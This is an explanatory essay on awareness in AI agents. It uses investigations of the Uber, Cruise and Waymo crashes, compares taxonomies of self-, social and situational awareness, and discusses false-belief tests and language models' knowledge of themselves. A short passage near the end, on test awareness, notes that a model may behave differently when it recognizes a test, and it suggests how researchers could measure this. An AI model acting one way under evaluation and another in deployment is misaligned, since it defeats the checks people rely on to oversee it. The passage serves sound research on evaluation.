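Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, her label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use her recent positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, parallel to the SUV. Its model of how things move was wrong too. The NTSB found that the design didn't consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it had continually classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never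 classified her as one.

The plan at 1.5 seconds was to pass her on the right, which would have been sensible if she had been stationary. But she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly detected that the woman was in the SUV's lane and a collision was imminent, although it classified her as a bicycle. But Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary hard braking, so it had designed the software to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the software still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. A better record of her position at 1.2 seconds would have changed nothing, because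 the remaining problem was how the software used that information.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The software's errors therefore don't fully explain the death, but they are unusually good evidence about representation. The car reported no sensor faults, and the software repeatedly detected something at the pedestrian's position. The software lost her history because of a documented rule, so nobody has to infer that loss from how the car behaved.

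Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is easier to achieve for a crash the engineers have already studied than for one they have not seen.

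Volvo ran a different simulation using the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking, which had been off because Uber's software was driving. The simulated SUV avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic, but they still suggest that a much simpler system could have done better. Volvo's system is not purely reactive, because it also has to recognize pedestrians and work out whether they are on a collision path.

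### A person under the car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove about another 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis with a California regulator.

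The taxi's software consistently tracked the woman as a pedestrian while she crossed the road. Its tracking became intermittent after the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi began braking only in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her only if it had started braking by the time she landed, and thought a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either.

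The taxi's second movement is much harder to excuse. Its software detected a collision and used tracking data from just before the impact to locate it. At that moment the lidar was detecting only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the taxi when she was in front of it, and the software classified the impact as a side collision.

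A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software responded to a side collision by pulling over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the location as a place to stop. The taxi set off again 1.83 seconds after it first touched her and reached 7.7 mph.

Exponent identified the software's mistaken inference of a side collision, made from a brief, partial view, as the root cause of this movement. It identified an error stored in the map before the trip as a contributing factor. Brooks's objection to stored models fits the map error well, since the taxi was in an acceptable place and left because of a mark on its map. But looking at the road again wouldn't have helped the woman unless the software had connected what it sensed with the person it had just hit.

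The taxi's left-hand wide-angle camera captured her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds after the impact, her body's resistance to the movement triggered the traction control. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation differed enough from that of the other wheels for the software to register a fault and order an immediate stop. Images show her leg around that wheel, so the taxi probably stopped because of her, but its software had recorded a malfunction.

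When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as if it were a person. This guards well against the label switching that occurred in Tempe, but it can't correct a wrong location, which was the problem this time.

Exponent also observed that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. An agent could do the same without a detailed model of the accident, using a very simple form of object permanence. It would be enough to remember that a person was just ahead, that the car then hit something, and that nobody has seen her move away.

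Cruise paid for the investigation, and Exponent didn't have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Koopman's (2024) analysis of the crash and its aftermath is based mostly on the same published investigation, so it isn't an independent check on the technical facts.

### An officer hidden by traffic

A Waymo robotaxi crash most resembles the case of the robot that turned its back on the door. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarizes the company's recall filing, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection on 8 May 2026. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the robotaxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

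A Reuters report confirms the central point of the AutoSpies article, which has a mocking tone and comes from a car-enthusiast site. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a robotaxi that followed an officer's directions and had a collision after something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the resulting recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

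An officer's signal to stop normally stays in force until the officer gives a different signal. Suppose the officer has a 1 in 30 chance of waving the car on in any given second. If the car loses sight of the officer for five seconds, the probability that the order still stands is (29/30)⁵, or about 0.84. An empty-looking intersection should hardly reduce this probability, because officers often hold cars back for traffic they can't see from the car.

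AutoSpies concludes that the car "apparently forgot" the order, which is one possible explanation. The software could also have kept a record of the order but treated it as expired once the officer was out of view, or given it less weight than the clear road. The car would have moved off in all three cases, so telling them apart would require its internal data, or at least a test in which a screen hides the officer for different lengths of time. In each case, the car failed to act on information about something it could no longer see.

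Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November 2026.

### School buses that seemed to be waiting

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

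The cars had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding to a bus, its software sometimes determined that the car was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. In Endsley's three levels, this looks like a failure of comprehension rather than perception.

The feature already existed when the problem appeared. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 and changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The first known incident was on 22 September. Comparing the cars before and after the release is a little like an engineering comparison that changes one part of an agent, although a software release can change many things at once. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

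The company said its fix prevents the software from prioritizing moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus. This changes how the car responds when the software detects that it is in the way, but doesn't necessarily prevent false detections.

A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it was examining had happened after Waymo reported that every car had the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The later incidents may have had a different cause, or Waymo's original explanation may have been incomplete. The inquiry was meant to find out, so it is too early to treat the case as a settled example of a misread scene.

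Another Waymo recall, by contrast, involved a car that detected the danger but responded wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Its uncertainty about the danger may have been reasonable, but driving slowly into deep water is a poor compromise between stopping and carrying on. Someone who saw only the car entering the water could easily have concluded that it had not detected the flood.

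### What crash reports leave out

Investigators write long reports about crashes and almost nothing about ordinary trips. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. The software may have lost a pedestrian's tracking history on many of those trips, without consequence because the person stopped or the car was far enough away. It may also have tracked thousands of people correctly. The crash report can show that the software had this fault, but not how often the fault mattered.

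Those 50,000 trips also provided little evidence that the software could handle someone crossing mid-block, unless people often did so in front of the cars. This is an example of Nayebi's point that success can't show whether an agent makes distinctions its tests never require.

Cruise's own figures have a similar limitation. The San Francisco collision was the first in which one of its driverless cars injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving. At an average of 20 mph, that would be about 250,000 hours. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around one per 100 million hours, which he considers impossible with current AI components. At that rate, Cruise's record would have to be about 400 times longer to include one failure, on average.

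Records of failures can be incomplete or slow to arrive. For the first few hours after the San Francisco collision, the longest video available to Cruise's staff lasted 14 seconds, and the company's communications team drafted a statement that the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. The full 45-second video showed it driving on. Recall filings often give much less detail than crash investigations. In the flood filing, the space for describing the cause is blank.

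Sifakis argues that trust in an autonomous agent should depend partly on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, and he criticizes current evaluations for assessing only behaviour. The Cruise taxi's final stop supports his argument. Stopping was the right thing to do because a person was underneath the taxi, but it stopped because of a wheel fault. That reason can be found only in the internal logs, not in a record of the taxi's movements.

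## Separating external awareness from self-awareness and social awareness

When the Cruise taxi's software recorded a wheel fault, it mistook an external problem for a problem with the car. Such mistakes are easy to make because a single reading often depends on both the agent and its surroundings. This also makes it hard to separate external awareness from self-awareness, and researchers who classify kinds of awareness have drawn the boundary in different places.

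### Three ways to divide awareness

In *AI Awareness*, Li and colleagues use four categories: metacognition (monitoring and regulating one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. They limit situational awareness to "the non-agent environment", meaning information that isn't inherently tied to any one agent or group. They do this partly because engineers usually build an AI agent for a particular setting, so people easily conflate what the agent knows about that setting with what it knows about itself.

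Li and colleagues don't keep to this boundary consistently. They let an agent's situational model include its processor load and memory use in some cases. One of their examples of situational awareness is a self-driving car that monitors nearby vehicles, most of which have drivers.

*Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) defines environment-awareness as understanding the "objects, systems, and beings in the environment", and agent-awareness as understanding other agents, including their minds. It defines a being as anything that can both sense and act, and an agent as a being with a mind and goals, so a colleague walking down the corridor belongs to both categories. This overlap makes some sense, because a robot can know where the colleague is without knowing what she wants. But it suggests that a taxonomy should classify facts about the colleague rather than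 the colleague herself.

Rosenbloom's definition of understanding is more problematic because it requires an agent to sense its model, the thing modelled and the relationship between them. Read strictly, it means that the robot facing the wall is not aware of the door behind it, which is the kind of case that external awareness should cover. But he allows some sensations to be internal, so he may have intended a looser definition.

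Meertens and colleagues provisionally divide awareness into five dimensions: spatial, temporal, metacognitive, agentive and self-awareness. They use "self-awareness" only for awareness of the body. No single dimension covers the surroundings, so a robot's information about a door can fall under several. The door's location would be spatial, whether it is still closed a minute later would be temporal, and whether the robot could push it open would be agentive.

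Their approach grew out of the EMERGE project on robot swarms. In *EMERGE*, Bacciu, Ambriola and colleagues (2024) listed situational awareness alongside bodily, spatial and temporal awareness. CORDIS's *Emergent awareness from minimal collectives*, the project's progress report up to March 2025, omits situational awareness and lists the same five dimensions as Meertens and colleagues. Dropping it was probably sensible, since a robot's situation includes its location, its body and the time.

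The table applies the three taxonomies to facts that a delivery robot might store. Some of the placements are a matter of interpretation.

| Fact | Li and colleagues | Rosenbloom | Meertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door behind the robot is probably still closed | situational | environment | spatial and temporal |
| The robot is in corridor B | situational or self | self and environment | spatial |
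| The robot's battery is low | self | self | self |
| The robot is only 85% sure about the door | metacognition | self | metacognitive |
| A colleague is walking towards the door | social or situational | environment and agent | spatial and temporal |
| The colleague thinks the door is open | social | agent | metacognitive |

The taxonomies agree only on how to classify the battery. Meertens et al. place the colleague's belief under metacognition because they treat inferring others' mental states as related to monitoring one's own.

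These choices affect what people conclude about actual systems. Li and colleagues rate self-driving cars "high" in situational awareness and give them none of the other three kinds. If that is right, an agent can have a great deal of external awareness and no self-awareness. But a self-driving car has to estimate its own position and check its own sensors, so the rating is only plausible if neither counts as self-awareness. The ratings are also judgements, not measurements. Li and colleagues rate chatbots built on language models "low" in social awareness, but in the same review credit them with "robust mental-state reasoning in text".

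### When one kind of awareness affects another

Two kinds of awareness can be distinct by definition but still depend on each other in practice. Meertens and colleagues describe this with two terms from experimental psychology. *Separable* dimensions, such as colour and shape, can be analysed independently, whereas *integral* dimensions, such as hue and saturation, always occur together.

Psychologists test whether people can attend to one property of an object while ignoring another by timing them as they sort cards. Variation in colour hardly affects how fast people sort by shape, but variation in saturation slows them down when they sort by hue, because they can't ignore it. In a similar experiment, a robot could be asked to locate a box while the experimenter varies something about the robot's body, such as the pressure in one tyre. If its estimates of the box's location get worse, its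 external awareness depends on its information about itself.

This is a stricter test than showing that one ability can exist without the other. Meertens and colleagues point out that a network can learn to detect duration without any spatial input, so temporal awareness doesn't require spatial awareness. But in an agent that has both, an error in one could still cause errors in the other.

Lee, Meertens and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Examination of Awareness in Artificial Systems*, varied two kinds of awareness together in a swarm of robots that move boxes around a warehouse. The robots knew either which quadrant a box was in or its exact location, and they could either detect that they had a fault or diagnose it. Of the four combinations, the one with the most information about both boxes and faults was not the most efficient.

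The result doesn't show that spatial and bodily awareness interfered with each other. The invented figures below, in boxes delivered per hour, describe two swarms that would both produce this result.

| Information about boxes | Information about faults | Swarm A | Swarm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| quadrant | detection | 50 | 50 |
| exact location | detection | 60 | 60 |
| quadrant | diagnosis | 45 | 56 |
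| exact location | diagnosis | 55 | 52 |

In both swarms, the best combination is exact location with simple fault detection. In swarm A, the two kinds of information have independent effects. Exact locations always add 10 boxes, and diagnosis always reduces the total by 5, perhaps because it takes time. In swarm B, exact locations add 10 boxes when robots only detect faults but subtract 4 when robots diagnose them. The difference between these effects, −4 − 10 = −14, measures the *interaction*. An interaction would be evidence that the two kinds of awareness are integral in this task, while one near zero would suggest that they are separable.

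Extra information could reduce efficiency for ordinary reasons. For example, robots that know a box's exact location might all head for it and block each other. Even if diagnosis reduces efficiency, it might be worthwhile on another measure, such as how well the swarm copes when several robots break down.

The result is a problem for the way EMERGE planned to measure awareness. Bacciu and colleagues proposed measuring it as the difference in a system's performance with and without a given capacity. If a swarm delivers fewer boxes once its robots can diagnose their faults, diagnosis gets a negative score, even though the robots have more information about themselves. The method measures how useful the information is for one task, so it can't by itself show how much information the robots have.

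### What the agent caused and what the world caused

When an agent moves, its input changes. To find out what is happening around it, the agent has to work out how much of that change it caused.

Suppose a robot turns its camera by about 0.6 degrees, which should shift the image by 8 pixels, but the image shifts by 10. If the robot subtracts the 8 pixels it expected, 2 remain that the camera's turn doesn't account for. Human brains seem to do something similar with eye movements. The room appears steady when people move their eyes normally, but it seems to jump when they gently push on one eyelid with a finger, because the brain didn't command that movement and so didn't predict its effect.

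The leftover 2 pixels could mean that something in the room moved, or that the motor turned the camera 25% further than it should have. If only one patch of the image shifted by the extra 2 pixels, an object probably moved, but if the entire image did, the motor is a more likely explanation than the whole room moving. Passengers on a stationary train can mistake another train's motion for their own when it pulls out beside them and fills the window.

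Moving the camera sideways is harder to correct for, because nearby things then shift more than distant ones. For a camera that shifts by 8 pixels in the example above, the shift in pixels is

800 × distance moved ÷ distance to the object

If the robot moves 10 centimetres to the side, a wall 4 metres away shifts by 20 pixels in its camera image and a chair 2 metres away shifts by 40. If the robot estimates the chair's distance as 4 metres, it will subtract only 20 pixels and wrongly conclude that the chair moved. To subtract the effect of its own movement, the robot therefore needs information about its surroundings, in this case how far away objects are.

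The dependence can also be useful. Meertens and colleagues mention a soft robot that combines sensors for its own body with sensors for its surroundings, so it can estimate its position even when it can't see.

In *Error Detection in Swarm Robotics*, Lau (2012) says that real-world robot swarms must be able to distinguish the effects of a faulty component from those of a change in the environment. Lau notes that earlier work had studied single robots and largely ignored how a fault detector should adapt when the environment changes.

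A robot can more easily tell a fault in its own motor from a change in its environment if it can observe other robots nearby. Suppose a robot suddenly moves at half speed, and a wet floor is five times as likely as a motor fault. Each neighbour would have a 90% chance of being slow too on a wet floor, compared with 1% on a dry one. If the robot sees one neighbour moving normally, the odds change from 5 to 1 for a wet floor to about 2 to 1 for a fault. If it sees three neighbours moving normally, the odds are nearly 200 to 1 for a fault.

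### What the agent can and can't affect

Another way to separate an agent from its surroundings is to divide the state into what its actions can affect, x, and what they can't, e. For a delivery robot that crosses a railway line, x might be the robot's position and e the train's. The division is valid if

P(x′, e′ | x, e, a) = P(x′ | x, e, a) · P(e′ | e)

where a is the robot's action and x′ and e′ are the values at the next step. The last factor contains neither x nor a, so the train does whatever it was going to do, wherever the robot is. The train can still affect the robot, since e appears in the factor for x′.

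Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) used this division in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, mainly to help agents learn faster. Some of the variation in an agent's reward may come from e, which makes the effects of the agent's own actions harder to see. If a route's reward has a variance of 1 from the robot's actions and 9 from the weather, removing the weather's contribution lets the robot estimate the route's value equally well from a tenth as many trips.

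The division also makes the world model smaller. With 20 values of x, 50 of e and 4 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 4 million entries (1,000 × 4 × 1,000). Two separate tables need 80,000 entries for x (20 × 50 × 4 × 20) and 2,500 for e (50 × 50), or 82,500 in total.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, studied a stricter case in which e doesn't affect x either, and the reward depends only on x. In this case, an agent can completely ignore e, such as a television playing in the background, without losing any reward, and it will learn faster if it does.

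But an agent that discards e has less external awareness. If somebody later asks the robot what was on television, it won't be able to answer. The loss is more serious if an engineer applies the strict version where only the looser one holds. A robot trained to keep only what it can control would discard information about the train, because its actions don't affect when the train comes.

The division between x and e differs from the division between the self and its surroundings. A box the robot can push is outside the robot but belongs to x, while the gradual ageing of the robot's battery may belong to e. The division between x and e also depends on what the agent can do. If an engineer gives the robot a horn, some of the people around it now belong to x instead of e, because the robot can affect where they go.

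People are difficult to place in e even when the robot doesn't sound its horn. When they notice the robot, they step aside or wait to let it pass. If the robot's model predicts that people will move as if the robot weren't there, it will underestimate how often they get out of the way, and the robot may wait indefinitely at the edge of a busy corridor. To predict what people will do, the robot needs some information about what they have noticed.

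### Predicting a person as an object and as a mind

A robot can predict a person's path from position and speed, as it would a rolling ball's. If the person and the robot are both four seconds from the point where their paths cross, the robot should predict a collision based on position and speed alone.

Suppose the colleague gives way 80% of the time if she has seen the robot, but only 5% of the time if she hasn't. Her speed and position are the same in both cases, so a program that treats her as a moving object makes the same prediction for both, while a program that takes account of her line of sight makes a different prediction for each. An experimenter can therefore test for this kind of social awareness by keeping a person's movement constant and changing only what the person can see.

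The robot sometimes also needs to know what she saw earlier. Suppose she saw that the door was open ten minutes ago and has been in a windowless office since, while the robot has just seen that it is closed. If, like the robot in the original example, she estimates a 0.1 chance of a change each minute, she should now assign a probability of about 0.45 to "closed", which is below the two-thirds threshold at which the detour becomes faster. The robot should therefore take the detour itself but expect her to try the door.

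To make both predictions, the robot needs two records of the same door, its own and an estimate of hers. It can update both with the same rule, as long as it applies that rule to her observations when updating the estimate. External and social awareness can therefore use mostly the same mechanisms while storing different information.

Psychologists test children for this ability with *false-belief tasks*. In the standard version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child then has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, which typically developing children give from about the age of four.

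A child who says "the box" might not understand that Sally can be wrong, might have lost track of the story, or might find it hard to name a place where the marble no longer is. A *false-photograph* task helps distinguish these explanations. Someone photographs the marble in the basket and then moves the marble to the box, and the child has to say where it is in the photograph. The child must still keep the old location separate from the current one, but doesn't have to reason about what anyone believes. Many autistic children do poorly on false-belief tasks but well on false-photograph tasks, which is evidence that the two abilities are separable.

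The tasks don't match perfectly, because the photograph correctly shows where the marble was when the picture was taken, while Sally has a false belief about where the marble is now. A signpost pointing the wrong way is a closer comparison, because it also misrepresents the present. If children found the signpost as hard as the belief, their difficulty might be with misrepresentation in general and not with minds.

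A task also needs a version in which Sally watches Anne move the marble. Otherwise, a program that always names the first location would get a perfect score without keeping track of what Sally knows.

Language models have improved greatly at false-belief tasks. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 75% of a set of 40 tasks by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, while the older GPT-3 failed nearly all of them. GPT-4's score is about a child's level, but both models are now several generations old. GPT-4 was also better at following stories of every kind, so the scores can't show that it was specifically better at reasoning about minds. Comparing physical and social reasoning would require matched versions of the same stories, with a photograph or signpost in place of a person's belief. If GPT-4's scores on those had risen by the same amount, better tracking of objects could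 explain the whole improvement.

These stories are also a weak test of how well a model can use social awareness in its surroundings. The text states who saw what, but a robot in a corridor has to infer from the angle of a person's head whether that person noticed it. Li and colleagues list sensitivity to wording and contamination from training data among the common problems with tests of AI awareness. Both are likely with stories as widely published as Sally's.

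### Facts about the self and the surroundings together

Some facts can't be assigned to the agent or its surroundings alone. A robot's position, for example, is always relative to something else. The doorway example for simultaneous localization and mapping showed how this links errors in the robot's estimated position to errors in its map.

A robot swarm without a map of the building is an even clearer example. In *Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms*, Jones and Hauert (2024) define spatial awareness as a robot's awareness of its own location relative to the whole swarm. Their robots observe their neighbours and exchange messages with them, which lets the swarm build a shared set of coordinates without a central computer. Other roboticists have called a robot's knowledge of its place in a swarm positional *self*-awareness.

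Suppose three robots, A, B and C, stand in a line. B measures A as 3 metres to its left, and C measures B as 4 metres to its left. Their positions could be 0, 3 and 7 metres, or 100, 103 and 107. The robots could not tell these apart by observing each other, so they can learn only their relative positions.

If A now measures C as 7.6 metres away, the three readings disagree by 0.6 metres. With equally reliable sensors, the best solution changes each reading by 0.2 metres, giving distances of 3.2, 4.2 and 7.4 metres. B's estimate of its own distance from A changes because of a measurement B took no part in. The new measurement improves the robots' information about both themselves and each other.

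Language models have a similar problem with facts about themselves. The Situational Awareness Dataset tests whether they know details such as their name, number of parameters and training. Li and colleagues discuss the dataset under self-awareness, although they also say it targets situational awareness in general. They report that even top models such as Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored only about two thirds of the maximum.

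A model's knowledge of facts about itself, such as its number of parameters, can reasonably be called either external awareness or self-awareness. The number is a fact about the world that any model could learn from a news article. It becomes self-knowledge only when the model also knows that it is the model in question. A researcher could measure this difference by asking a model about itself by name and then asking the same questions using "you".

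Knowing that one is being tested combines external awareness with self-awareness. Suppose a message has an artificial style that occurs in 60% of tests and 1% of ordinary conversations. A model in public use, where 1% of conversations are tests, should assign a probability of 0.38 to being tested. A model in development, where 90% of conversations are tests, should assign 0.998. Both models receive the same message and know the same things about how tests look, but they should reach different conclusions because they know different things about their own circumstances.

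Test awareness also makes behavioural tests harder to interpret, because a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. A researcher who wants to know which kind of information a model lacks could show it a transcript of another model's conversation and ask whether the conversation was a test. If the model can recognize a test in the transcript but not in its own conversations, it probably knows what tests look like but doesn't apply that knowledge to its own situation.

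Some self-knowledge seems to go beyond general knowledge about AI. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 predicted their own future outputs better than other models could predict them. If a model relied only on public information about language models, another model should predict it equally well. But in another study they cite, ten models couldn't reliably recognize their own earlier answers. Self-awareness may consist of several abilities that don't always occur together.

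### When training keeps information separate

Whether an agent needs to store these kinds of information separately depends partly on its tasks. Nayebi extends his work on memory to this question and finds that low average regret on tests that come in blocks selects for *informational modularity*.

Suppose half of a robot's tests depend only on whether a door is closed, and the other half only on whether its own battery is low. The two facts vary independently, so there are four possible combinations, and any two of them differ in a fact that some of the tests depend on. If the robot's memory is the same whether or not the battery is low, it will get half of the battery tests wrong, for an average regret of about a quarter. A robot with much lower regret must keep information about both facts.

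The argument depends on the door's state and the battery's state varying independently. If the door closes every evening, just when the battery runs low, only two of the four combinations occur. The robot can then pass every test by tracking only whether it is evening. It would be using the same information for itself and its surroundings, and would start making mistakes once someone charged it at noon, because the battery would no longer be low when the door closed.

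Even an agent that represents both facts may not store them separately. Suppose one unit in a network is on when the door is closed, and a second is on when exactly one of "door closed" and "battery low" is true. Together, the two units encode both facts. If the door is closed and the battery is low, the first unit is on and the second is off. A researcher who then switches off the first unit, intending to change only what the network represents about the door, also changes what it represents about the battery, because two units that are both off encode "door open, battery not low".

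Nayebi's theorems allow codes like this. He shows that, under assumptions that rule out unnecessary memory, any two agents whose regret approaches zero must make the same distinctions where these matter for decisions. But their codes need to match only up to a reversible recoding, and the mixed code is a reversible recoding of the simple one.

He also finds that when an agent's tests come from a mixture of regimes, low regret selects for internal variables that track which regime the agent is in. A delivery robot might work in a building that is sometimes busy and sometimes quiet. When the building is busy, doors open and close more often, people are less likely to notice the robot, and its trips take longer. One stored variable for "busy" could improve its predictions about all three. If a researcher switched that variable to "quiet" during busy hours, the robot should become too confident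 about the state of the door behind it and that people have seen it, and too optimistic about its arrival time.
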